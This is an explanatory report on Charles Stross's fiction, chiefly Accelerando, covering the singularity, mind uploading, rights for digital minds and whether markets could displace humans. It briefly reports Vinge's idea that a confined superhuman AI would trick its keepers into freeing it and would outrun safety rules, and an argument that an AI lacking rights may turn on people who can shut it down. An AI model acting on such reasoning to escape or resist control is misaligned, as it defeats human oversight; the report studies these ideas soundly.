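# Accelerando's Vile Offspring and Charles Stross's fiction of posthuman economic succession

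## The novels, their author and the ideas they build on

Charles Stross (born 1964) is a British science fiction writer who lives in Edinburgh. Between 2003 and 2013 he published five novels about futures in which machines, or people who have turned themselves into software, have outgrown ordinary human beings. The best known is *Accelerando* (2005), which follows three generations of one family. By its last third, minds far beyond human ability, which the human refugees call the Vile Offspring, have taken over the inner solar system without a war. They trade with one another in ways that people cannot follow, and people can no longer afford to keep anything.

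### The author

Stross worked in pharmacy and software before he wrote fiction full-time, as he recounts in an online discussion, Lebkowsky's *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky* (2003). He qualified as a pharmacist in 1987, slept badly whenever he suspected he had poisoned somebody, and went back to university for a one-year conversion degree in computer science. After about four years of technical writing, he moved to Scotland and joined a succession of start-ups. The last was Datacash, where he was the first programmer, hired two weeks before the company existed. He left two months after it floated on the stock market. His next job disappeared in the dot-com crash of early 2000 before he could start it. From June of that year he worked freelance, about 90% journalism and 10% fiction, and he dropped the journalism in the autumn of 2003.

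Stross produced the earliest fiction relevant here in 1998 and early 1999, before the crash. He wrote "Lobsters", which became the first chapter of *Accelerando*, and finished the novel that became *Singularity Sky*. His time as a programmer in a fast-growing company gave him the starting point for the *Accelerando* stories. In a 2026 post on the forum Hacker News, under the username cstross, he dated "Lobsters" to 1998 and added that the direction of things was already obvious by then. He is still publishing. Stross (2026), in *Charlie's Diary*, announced *The Regicide Report*, the last novel in the main run of a long, unrelated series about a secret British agency that deals with occult threats.

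### Five books, three futures

*Singularity Sky* (2003) and its sequel *Iron Sunrise* (2004) are space operas set in the same future, in which an artificial intelligence called the Eschaton forbids time travel. According to Author Wars' *Festival of Fools*, the small publisher Big Engine had scheduled the first book under that title for 2003 but shut down before printing it. The American publisher Ace released it instead.

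*Accelerando* is a standalone novel. *Saturn's Children* (2008) and *Neptune's Brood* (2013) share the third future, in which humanity has died out and its robots live on. Locus' *Charles Stross* (2011) describes *Saturn's Children* as a homage to the American science fiction writer Robert Heinlein and lists Hugo and Prometheus nominations for it. SF Encyclopedia's *Stross, Charles* identifies the specific influence as Heinlein's *Friday* (1982), which also has an artificial woman as its heroine. *Neptune's Brood* takes place long afterwards, and its plot centres on "slow money", a currency for trade between stars, and a swindle involving a colony that does not exist. The three futures have different histories, and a rule in one, such as the Eschaton's ban, does not apply in the others.

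*Accelerando* is a fixup, a novel assembled from stories first published separately. All nine ran in *Asimov's Science Fiction* when Gardner Dozois was its editor. Stross writes in the acknowledgements to *Accelerando* (2005) that the work took him five years, a personal record. In July 2002, a poster in Slashdot's *Charles Stross Interview* thread was already calling the cycle *Accelerando*, the musical term for "speeding up".

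| Part | Stories and their issues of *Asimov's* | Mainly follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow Takeoff | "Lobsters" (June 2001), "Troubadour" (Oct/Nov 2001), "Tourist" (Feb 2002) | Manfred Macx |
| 2. Point of Inflexion | "Halo" (June 2002), "Router" (Sept 2002), "Nightfall" (April 2003) | Amber, his daughter |
| 3. Singularity | "Curator" (Dec 2003), "Elector" (Oct/Nov 2004), "Survivor" (Dec 2004) | Sirhan, her son |

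Ace published *Accelerando* on 5 July 2005. Stross also released it as a free e-book, under a licence that lets anyone copy it but not sell or alter it. It won the 2006 Locus Award for best science fiction novel and was shortlisted for the Hugo, Arthur C. Clarke, John W. Campbell Memorial and British Science Fiction Association awards. "Lobsters" had earlier been nominated on its own for the Hugo and Nebula awards.

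### The plot of *Accelerando*

In early twenty-first-century Amsterdam, Manfred Macx patents ideas, signs over the rights, and lives on what the people he makes rich give him in thanks. He finds a place in space for some uploaded lobsters that want to get away from humans. He marries and divorces Pamela, who pursues tax exiles for the American revenue service, and they have a daughter, Amber.

In her teens Amber escapes her mother by making herself the legal slave of a shell company and sets up her own tiny state near Jupiter. A copy of her mind then leaves with 62 others, in a ship the size of a drink can, for an alien communications router three light years away. Beyond it they find a vast computer whose builders have vanished. Feral corporations and scavengers have overrun it, and the travellers barely get out.

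They come home bankrupt. The Amber who stayed behind has had a son, Sirhan, and died. The Vile Offspring are taking the inner planets apart to build computers, and they trade through Economics 2.0, a system that no unmodified human can join. The remaining humans live in cities floating in Saturn's atmosphere. Amber stands for election there on a plan to flee, and loses, but the lobsters offer ships to any uploads willing to explore for them. The last story is set generations later, around the star where the router orbits. Aineko, once Manfred's robot cat and now vastly cleverer than the family, returns and offers to leave them alone for good if Manfred agrees to a request.

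### The singularity

A *singularity*, in the sense Stross adopted, is a supposed point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that human life after it cannot be predicted. The idea came to him through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. SF Encyclopedia ranks the idea above every other influence on Stross's career.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four possible routes: computers that wake up, networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Because designing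 minds is itself a mental task, he argued, a smarter mind would build a still smarter one in less time. Vinge credited the core of this idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who had described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and traced the word "singularity" to a remark by John von Neumann. But he thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity, and expected only a glut of inventions without it.

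Vinge thought nobody could stop the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, and a country that bans one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He thought competition would also defeat safety rules built into the machines. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and people competing with each other would favour the rivals. He expected locking the machine up to fail as well. He compared it to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to let them out.

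Vinge called a mind like that prisoner's, which is only faster than a human's, *weak superhumanity*. *Strong superhumanity* would be a different kind of mind. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at one human insight, and he suspected that most speculation about superintelligence had pictured only faster minds. He also allowed that superhuman machine intelligence might never emerge. If single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, hardware could level off before it became powerful enough.

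Vinge wrote that writers of technically careful science fiction felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most diligent extrapolations ended in something they could not know. Stross's three settings handle this problem differently. In the 2003 discussion Lebkowsky hosted, Stross called the Eschaton a "tap-dance around the yawning abyss of the Vingean singularity". In that setting, the singularity has already happened, and the superintelligence it produced mostly leaves people to their own affairs. A Strange Horizons reviewer accordingly classed *Singularity Sky* as post-singularity fiction. The robots of *Saturn's Children* have roughly human-level minds, so the problem hardly arises. *Accelerando* confronts the problem directly and handles it by following the people who fall behind.

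### Uploads and posthumans

An *upload* is a mind run as software after its brain has been scanned. The word also means the act of making one. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the classic description in his book *Mind Children* and adapted it for *After Life* (Moravec, 1989).

The patient lies awake with the skull open. A robot surgeon rests a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain, measures the top few millimetres, and writes a program that imitates that layer. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes feed the program's output into the neighbouring tissue in place of the layer's own signals, and the patient should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the cells, and starts on the next layer. At the end the skull is empty, the body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one with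 the same train of thought.

Moravec estimated roughly how much computing this would take. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain, each updated ten times a second, and a vision program needs about a hundred instructions to match one update, which makes a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times the volume, so he settled on a factor of 10,000 and got ten trillion instructions a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed in a little over twenty years. The weak point in his proposal is that the surgeon can write its programs only with "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture", which Moravec assumes in passing and nobody has.

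The consequences of uploading a mind matter more to the novels than the method. Moravec's patient can turn up a speed control and think a thousand times faster, keep a backup against accidents, run as two people at once, or travel between planets as a laser signal. Moravec proposed the same treatment for dolphins, whales and elephants. Stross calls the complete data file from which such a mind can run a *state vector*, a term that appears in the first few pages of *Accelerando*. A caller who seems to be a runaway Russian AI asks Manfred for help, and he suggests posting its state vector on a file-sharing network, where nobody could delete it but anyone could take a copy. The caller is horrified at the thought of losing its autonomy.

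*Posthuman* means descended from humans or their software, but no longer human in mind or body. Both Vinge and Moravec expected uploads to become posthuman even if everything went well. Vinge argued that a mind that never grew would repeat itself like a tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that did grow might lose all sense of kinship with the person it started as. Moravec expected people to trade memories and skills so freely that each would remember mostly other people's experiences.

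### Three ways to lose a world

In fiction, machines displace people in three main ways. The first is conquest, as in the *Terminator* films, where a defence computer called Skynet decides that all humans are a threat and sets out to exterminate them. The second is accident, as in Greg Bear's *Blood Music* (1985), where a biologist turns his own cells into tiny computers, smuggles them out of the laboratory in his bloodstream, and loses control of them. The third is competition, as in *Accelerando*, where the Vile Offspring need no hostility towards humans to force them to move, because they use matter and energy more profitably than humans can.

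This report calls the third route *economic succession*, in which one kind of mind replaces another through competition for resources, without conquest. Moravec described the mechanism before Stross published any of *Accelerando*. Joy (2000), the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, quoted the key passage from Moravec's book *Robot* in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an alarmed essay in *Wired*. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, "incidentally" driving prices beyond human reach. People who could not afford the necessities of life would be "squeezed out of existence". He compared them to South America's marsupials, most of which vanished within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient mammals from the north.

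He did think people had some protection, because real markets are not completely free and governments collect taxes. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) had already described an arrangement in which fully automated companies pay taxes, only humans vote, and the taxes fund a pension for all humans, with the retirement age gradually falling towards birth. The trouble would start in space, where voters would have no control. Company divisions whose parent firms had failed would compete there, as would humans who had given up their legal standing to expand without limit. Moravec called both kinds "Exes" and expected any that fell behind to be eaten for their materials. In a 1995 prediction collected by Elon University, he described the orphaned divisions as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", plundering nearby matter to make more machines.

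Stross mentions Moravec repeatedly in *Accelerando*, and the Vile Offspring closely resemble Moravec's Exes. But Stross is less confident than Moravec that the taxes would be collected. In the first chapter, Manfred sees the business news in his glasses while walking to a party. The pieces of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their legal departments, and they now create subsidiaries, float them and swap ownership so quickly that each company has ceased to exist by the time its tax demand arrives, while the same staff stay at the same desks in Mumbai, working on the same software.

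## The uploaded lobsters and the first rights of digital minds

### The defection

The first digital minds in *Accelerando* are lobsters, and they make contact by phone. A courier in Amsterdam hands Manfred a cheap, untraceable phone in a box. The caller has a thick Russian accent, introduces itself as "organization formerly known as KGB dot RU", and says it wants to defect. It taught itself English from *Teletubbies* and *Sesame Street* because it fears the licence terms on commercial translation software. Manfred takes it for a Cold War leftover. When he suggests a file-sharing network, it objects, "Am not open source!", and he throws the phone into a canal.

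The caller tries again the next day by text message, and this time Manfred traces the address to the Moscow Windows NT User Group, whose website the caller has broken into. The caller is a collective of California spiny lobsters, *Panulirus interruptus*, which a company called Bezier-Soros had uploaded one neuron at a time. They woke to the "noise of billion chewing stomachs", absorbed an expert system (a program that reasons from stored rules), gained language and self-awareness from it, and got out onto the internet. Manfred asks whether they are defecting for ideological or economic reasons. They answer that their reason is biological, and that they want to be away from humans before the singularity comes.

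Stross states the lobsters' objection to being open source in a single word, autonomy, but the rest of the chapter shows what that means. Anyone who downloads a public state vector can run it, edit it or put it to work without asking, so the lobsters would survive as a file but have no control over what happened to them.

Manfred finds a solution in a separate conversation with Bob Franklin, an investor in space technology who wants to build a factory on a comet that can make most of its own parts. Once the comet is more than a couple of light-minutes away, signals take too long for anyone on Earth to steer the machinery. Sending humans on a fifty-year run would cost too much, and Franklin doubts that anyone can write a suitable AI within the decade. Manfred offers him the lobsters as crew. In return he wants time on the deep-space tracking network to beam a copy of them towards the Andromeda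 galaxy, where astronomers think they have found alien computers. He intends the copy as an insurance policy for the lobsters, but proposes it before asking them.

Franklin assumes that he will buy the lobsters from Bezier as intellectual property. Manfred calls them free citizens and refuses to help deprive them of their civil rights. That morning he also patented the use of lobster-derived autopilots in spacecraft and gave the rights to a foundation, so Franklin can't easily go around him. Unless Franklin gives the lobsters an employment contract, there is no deal. Franklin grumbles but agrees to talk to them.

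Pamela, who is at the table, explains where the technology is heading. Bezier is interested in uploading because he has an incurable brain tumour, and he has moved on to cats. He hopes to give the Pentagon uploaded kittens as guidance systems for smart bombs instead of paying the tax he owes. Somebody has also been leaving dead kittens for Manfred, the latest with its brain scooped out. Pamela says she knows nothing about them, but at the end of the chapter she puts another box outside his door.

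### From one contract to a constitutional amendment

"Tourist", the third chapter, is set eight or nine years later. The lobsters run a mining colony on a comet, and Franklin has died of a brain tumour. In Amsterdam he had dismissed the lobsters as "just software", and Manfred had warned him that people would one day say the same of him, as they now do. His followers, the Franklin Collective, hold a few petabytes of recordings of his mind and take turns running a partial copy of him in their own heads. He cannot legally direct the fortune he left behind.

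Manfred now works for Gianni Vittoria, an Italian politician who is trying to pass an Equal Rights Amendment. The amendment would let every sapient being vote, own property and upload itself. Gianni traces the campaign to the lobsters, and asks where everyone will be in fifty years if uploads fall under copyright law instead of civil rights law. Manfred's colleague Annette imagines that if the amendment fails, anyone who dies will become property and anyone made without parental DNA will be born a slave.

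Gianni needs the Collective's money and lobbying, and he is prepared to offer Franklin control of his own affairs in exchange. But the Collective opposes the amendment because it thinks "one person, one vote" is obsolete. It asks whether a vote belongs to each warm body or each sapient individual, and what a mind spread over several bodies should get. Manfred partly agrees. He points out that people who had their heads frozen in the twentieth century lost all their rights because the law did not treat death as reversible, and he asks how the law should treat Franklin whenever his followers stop running him. He wants a new definition of a person that also covers sentient corporations and people who leave group minds. He wants it soon because he suspects that a signal from less than three light years away is an alien visitor's state vector, sent in exchange for the lobsters'. The Collective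 agrees to consider a provisional framework, but the chapter ends with the vote undecided.

### Thirty neurons above a lobster's stomach

Early in the first chapter, Manfred learns from his newsfeed that researchers in San Diego are uploading lobsters, "starting with the stomatogastric ganglion". Stross does not explain the term, which refers to a cluster of about thirty neurons that works the muscles of a lobster's stomach. One part drives the gastric mill, a set of stomach teeth that grinds food the animal has swallowed whole. Another produces the faster pyloric rhythm, which squeezes and filters the ground food. The upload began with this ganglion, which is presumably why the lobsters woke to the sound of chewing.

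Neuroscientists like this circuit because it is small, its cells are large, and the same cells turn up in every animal. It also keeps up its rhythm in a dish after it has been cut out. From the 1970s onwards, laboratories worked out the wiring diagram by putting electrodes into two cells at a time, stimulating one and watching the other. One of the leading groups worked in San Diego on *Panulirus interruptus*. In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues there published an experiment that resembles one step of Moravec's surgery. They built an electronic neuron, connected it in both directions to living cells of a pyloric circuit whose rhythm had broken down, and restored the normal rhythm.

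The same circuit also shows why a wiring diagram is not enough. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder ran about twenty million versions of a three-cell computer model of the pyloric circuit, each with different connection strengths and cell properties. Very different settings produced almost identical rhythms, so someone who knew the wiring and the rhythm could not work out a particular lobster's settings. Chemicals released by other nerves also alter the cells and connections, so one circuit can produce several rhythms.

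### Where brain emulation stands

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish simulation from emulation, which the word "upload" tends to blur. A *simulation* matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an *emulation* does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. The lobsters and all the uploaded people in the novels are supposed to be emulations.

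An emulation needs a *connectome*, which is a map of every neuron and connection, and recordings of the neurons at work. Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph these under an electron microscope, and have software trace each cell from slice to slice while people correct its mistakes. Moravec's patient, by contrast, is awake and tests each layer with a button. The cost per neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

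Recording is harder because the animal has to be alive. By the autumn of 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete, about ten times over | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way in 2025 | About 80% |
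| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the female brain | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | A tiny sample, in patients |

Most of the public excitement in 2026 has been about flies. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a March demonstration in which Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a model of 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses to a fly's body in a physics simulator. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge, and fires when it passes a threshold. The simulated fly walks and grooms itself with a reported behavioural accuracy of 91%. It cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections.

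A larger map followed in September, covering the male fly's whole central nervous system of about 166,700 neurons (Popular AI, 2026, *Fruit fly brain AI is real*). According to a Chinese news report by 新智元, *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), the map took ten years and 44 person-years of proofreading, and within two days of its publication a graduate student had used GPT-6 Astra to make it fly around in *Minecraft*.

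A lobster has roughly 100,000 neurons, fewer than a fly, so judging by cell count, uploading one as in Stross's first chapter is now feasible. The file size in the story is also reasonable. Manfred asks Franklin for enough transmission time for "a couple of gigabytes", and fifty million synapses would take up 600 megabytes, at twelve bytes each to record the two cells connected and the strength of the connection.

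But nobody has yet uploaded a fly in Stross's sense. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the viral demonstrations and found that most of those whose code he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the one that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said that it was overtrained on a single track and made little use of what the fly saw. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, reports a test that he and colleagues at the University of Washington designed as a warning. They connected a worm's connectome to a model of a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one. Since a worm has no legs, the realism must have come from the trained network and the body model, so the walk is not evidence that anyone has captured a fly's brain.

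Emulating a human brain is much further off. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping one mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Better software has since cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, according to a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, but images of a human brain would still fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives. The Allen Institute, where one of the report's authors works, thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades away, whereas Manfred tells Pamela to expect one in a couple of years.

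### Manfred's argument, premise by premise

Manfred argues to Franklin, in bursts between drinks, that an uploaded animal is a mind, and that if somebody may own that mind, somebody may also own an uploaded human. He says the first case will set the rule for all later ones, so Franklin should hire the lobsters instead of buying them, for his own sake as well as theirs.

Franklin attacks the first premise, doubting that a neural network "hooked up to a syntax engine and a crappy knowledge base" is sentient. There is a decent case that living lobsters are sentient, and Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act of 2022 covers them. If sentience depends only on how a nervous system works, a faithful emulation of a sentient lobster would be sentient too. Many philosophers accept that sentience depends only on this, but others think a living body is essential, and no experiment has settled the question.

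The lobsters' own testimony is weaker evidence of a lobster's mind than it seems, because they can ask for help only through an expert system they have absorbed. As in the case of the worm with a fly's legs, an observer cannot tell which component is producing the impressive behaviour. A silent upload that simply behaved like a lobster would be better evidence, though it could not have asked Manfred for help.

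Pamela also argues that even if the kittens are minds, they are software, and nobody can kill something that another machine can reload. Manfred asks how she would like to wake up a thousand times inside a bomb and die each time. He has the better argument, because a backup preserves the kitten only as it was when it was saved. Each kitten that wakes in a bomb has its own experiences, which no later copy inherits, and the backup doesn't make them less frightening. But Pamela is right that deletion comes in degrees. Erasing a running copy five minutes after a backup destroys five minutes of a life, while erasing the only copy destroys all of it. Lawmakers who wanted to ban killing uploads would need to treat those acts differently, and to decide what anyone owes to a file that nobody ever runs.

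The second premise has a counterexample, since people already own animals with minds and nobody concludes that they may own each other. The law draws a line at the human species, and a parliament could extend it by protecting any upload that began as a human brain and leaving the rest as property. Annette's nightmare is partly a world with such a line, where minds without human parents are slaves. The line probably would not hold. The lobsters are already part lobster and part expert system, and Franklin is a patchwork of recordings filled in with pieces of other people. Once engineers can edit and merge minds, an upload could come only partly from a human brain, and owners would have a reason to understate the human share.

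Full human rights don't fit uploaded humans very well either, because uploads can be copied. If every copy gets a vote, whoever can afford the most computers can win any election. If only one copy counts, lawmakers must decide which one, and the others become property again. The Franklin Collective's complaint about "one person, one vote" exposes this real gap in the amendment, though it sounds elitist to Annette. Rights for uploads probably cannot work without some limit on copying them.

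The third premise is the weakest as Manfred states it. He tells Franklin that he is "setting a legal precedent", but a private contract does not bind any court, and almost a decade after the lobsters went to work, Gianni still needs an amendment to get uploads out of copyright law. A more modest version of the premise is defensible. Manfred knows of six other companies working on uploads, none of which is thinking about legal status. Once such companies own minds worth a lot of money, they will lobby to keep them, so it is easier to give the lobsters rights while they are still a curiosity, even if no judge ever cites the case.

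When Franklin presses him, Manfred stops claiming that lobsters are equal to humans. He says only that if nobody treats the lobsters as people, other uploads may not be treated as people either. This argument works on Franklin because it appeals to his self-interest, and he can accept it without believing that lobsters are sentient. It would have no force for somebody who never expected to become an upload.

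### Freedom as a form of property

The contract of employment is better than a bill of sale because it treats the lobsters as a party to the deal rather than as the goods. But they are fugitives who own nothing, while Franklin's side will own the comet, the processors they run on, and the radio link that is their only way out. Unlike a human employee who hates the job, the lobsters cannot leave a comet beyond Neptune unless their employer lets them transmit themselves elsewhere. An employer with access to their state vectors could also edit them to enjoy the work, after which their consent would mean nothing. To separate such a job from forced labour, a contract would need to guarantee at least a way to leave and a ban on editing without permission. It would also need a court willing to hear the lobsters' complaints. In the story, Manfred's bargaining power comes from a patent, a property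 right that the lobsters do not hold.

A digital mind that controlled a company could also use it to own the computer it runs on, or its own state vector. By the second chapter Manfred has set up a web of companies whose officers and shareholders are all other companies in the web, with rules written in the programming language Python. Real law may allow something similar. The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that existing rules for limited liability companies could let software control one with no human members. Stross returns to the idea in *Saturn's Children*, where robots own themselves through shell companies.

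But this kind of freedom is a form of property, and a mind can lose it as people lose property. A creditor can seize the company's assets, a rival can buy its shares, and a registrar can strike the company off for failing to file its accounts. A mind that exists as an asset of its own company can therefore lose its freedom in a bankruptcy, whereas a bankrupt human may lose a house but remains a free person.

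Gianni wants to get uploads away from copyright, but this part of property law could help the lobsters because it forbids unauthorised copying. If they held the copyright in their own state vector, they would have much of what they asked for on the phone, and nobody would have to amend a constitution first.

### The dispute over AI personhood

In the Amsterdam bar, two students argue in German about whether the Turing test (a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation) is a "Jim Crow law" that violates European human rights standards. Within two decades, real legislatures took up the related question of legal personhood for machines. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", liable for any damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a status. Idaho in 2022 and Utah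 in 2024 passed laws denying AI legal personhood.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a case for giving AI systems limited rights, whether or not those systems are conscious. They argue that an AI with its own goals and no legal standing has little to lose by turning on people, since people can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like. If it could own property, make contracts and sue, both sides would gain from continuing to trade. Manfred's bargain fits this pattern because the lobsters get a safe home in exchange for useful work.

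Opponents worry mainly about who is liable when something goes wrong. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that companies could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, leaving victims to sue a machine that no court can effectively punish. Pope Leo XIV made a similar argument in an address to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes him as saying that "machines are tools, not persons", and that granting them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and leaving people who are harmed to confront "a faceless entity". AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026) reports that he wanted the humans who develop AI agents to bear clear responsibility for what the agents do.

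The lobsters are a good test of this objection because they have broken into a Russian website. Under the Pope's rule, the website's owners could send the bill to Bezier's laboratory, which made the lobsters and let them escape. If the lobsters are free citizens and the laboratory is not liable, the owners must collect from defendants with no money. The objection is strong against any scheme that transfers liability from the maker to the machine, but weaker against rights as such, because a law could let an AI own property and make contracts while keeping its developer liable for the damage it does. Employers in many countries are similarly liable for harm that an employee causes at work.

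The Pope's distinction between tools and persons is also easier to apply to today's AI than to Stross's characters. Nobody expects to become a language model, so Manfred's appeal to self-interest would not persuade a legislator deciding what rights to give one. An uploaded human would be a machine with a person's memories, so a law that classed all machines as tools would also class Bob Franklin as a tool.

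## Could humans really be out-competed in a market? The argument tested

In *Accelerando*, the Vile Offspring trade through Economics 2.0, which no unmodified human can join, and people can no longer afford to keep anything. Whether a market could displace humans like this outside a novel depends on four premises:

1. Machine minds become better than people at every kind of work.
2. Anyone with the hardware can copy software, so machine minds multiply for as long as one more of them earns more than it costs to run.
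3. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they go to the highest bidder.
4. Governments and courts look after the people whose work and taxes they need.

If all four hold, people first lose their wages, because nobody needs their work. Next they lose their land, because they can't pay for it, and then the protection of the law, because no government depends on them any more. This can happen without anyone planning it, as long as buyers and sellers take the best offer they get.

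### Comparative advantage and the rent

The usual economic objection is that someone who is worse at everything still has something to sell. David Ricardo explained why in 1817 with an example in which Portugal makes both wine and cloth with less labour than England, yet both countries gain from trade.

The same reasoning works for people and machines. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals, while a person can write one report or cook two meals. The machine gives up five reports for each meal it cooks, but the person gives up only half a report. If they trade at two reports per meal, the person can cook for an hour and get four reports instead of writing one. The machine gets two meals for four reports, when it would have given up ten to cook them itself. The person has a *comparative advantage* in cooking, meaning that the person gives up less other work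 for each meal, and this can remain true however good the machine becomes.

*Superintelligence 17*, a post from an online reading group on philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machine intelligence, quotes an optimist who relies on this law. The speaker expects the people who work best with machines to become extremely wealthy and hire what amount to personal servants. These servants would also earn a fair amount, the speaker argues, because "the gains from trade are always there".

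Ricardo showed that people do better by trading than by not trading, but those gains may still be too small to live on. Suppose a tenant earns 10 units a day by trading with machines and could make only 6 alone. The land and energy the tenant needs cost 8 units a day. If a data-centre operator then offers 12 for the same land and energy, the price rises to 12, which is more than the tenant earns.

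| | Earns by trading | Pays in rent | Left each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant, before the machines bid | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Tenant, afterwards | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Owner of the same plot, afterwards | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The tenant still earns as much from trading as before, and more than from working alone, but is now two units short every day. Savings of 730 units would run out in a year. The owner is no worse off, and could move out and let the plot for 12. So owners could ignore the machines and go on trading with one another, as some people say humans could. Tenants can't return to the old economy because somebody else is using the land it depended on.

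A machine operator could easily outbid a farmer for land. With intensive farming, a thousand square metres of good land can just about feed one person, whose body runs on about 100 watts. Solar panels on the same plot would supply an average of 5 to 15 kilowatts, depending on the climate. Even at the low end, the operator could match the farmer's income by earning a fiftieth as much per watt, leaving aside the cost of the equipment.

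Even 10 units is a high estimate for the tenant. Ricardo took the number of workers in each country as fixed, and the machine in the cooking example buys meals only because its hours are scarce. Once anybody can make another copy, nobody will pay a person more than it costs to run a machine that does the same job. Whether a person can live on that wage depends on how much land and energy the machine needs to do a day's human work, compared with what the person needs to stay alive. If the machine needs a quarter as much, and the person's needs cost 12 units, the wage can't stay above 3. A lower rent wouldn't help, because it would cut the machine's costs in the same proportion.

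Humans can still earn a living as long as a machine needs more resources than they do to do the same work. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, uses roughly 700. But one chip can serve many customers at once, and a brain needs a body, food and somewhere to sleep. So people could stay competitive for some time in work that needs a great deal of computing, but lose work that needs less computing much earlier.

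Working horses have already been out-competed in a market. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark notes that England had 3.25 million of them in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. There was always some wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it no longer paid for their feed. The comparison with humans is limited, because people can own shares and vote.

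### Living on capital

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepts that machines would take nearly all the work but thinks humans could still live well. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he describes an economy run by *ems*, or uploaded human minds. Since anybody can copy a good worker, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em, so ems don't get rich by working either. The profits go to the owners of whatever is still scarce, such as land, hardware and patents, and at first those owners are human. Hanson thinks such an economy might double every month or so, and that even a modest portfolio would grow with it. He expects humans to live like retirees, but he warns that people without assets, insurance or charity could starve.

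That exception would cover a lot of people. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, the Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) wrote that the bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of total household wealth, while the top tenth hold 59%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*, described the same weakness in today's economy, where most Americans own too little capital to benefit. Hanson's retirement could work for humanity on average and still fail for a large part of it, unless somebody distributes shares or taxes the profits to pay a pension, as Moravec proposed.

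Even humans who own capital might lose their economic position, because people spend part of what their capital earns. Suppose humans own 99% of everything and software that owns itself has the other 1%. Capital returns 10% a year. The humans spend half of their return, while the software reinvests all of it. After about a century, each side owns half. The humans are by then more than 120 times richer, so they are doing very well in most ways. But if the price of land has kept pace with total wealth, it has risen almost 250-fold, and they can afford only half as much land as their ancestors could. Humans could slow this down by spending less, or prevent it by never letting software own itself, but that would rule out the property rights that would have protected the lobsters.

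All of this assumes that a deed or a share certificate still counts. An owner who can't defend a piece of land depends on somebody else to do it, and in a machine economy the courts and the police might be machines too. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 federal troops began driving the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

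Hanson answers that ems would need property law to deal with each other, and that robbing humans would endanger the whole system. He has a point, since retired people today keep their savings although younger people could easily overpower them. But retired people also vote, and everybody who might rob them hopes to retire. The Cherokee case is less encouraging, because it shows that a legal system can survive robbing one group if everybody else can tell that they don't belong to it. White landowners saw their Cherokee neighbours lose everything and went on trusting their own deeds.

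### Later versions of the argument

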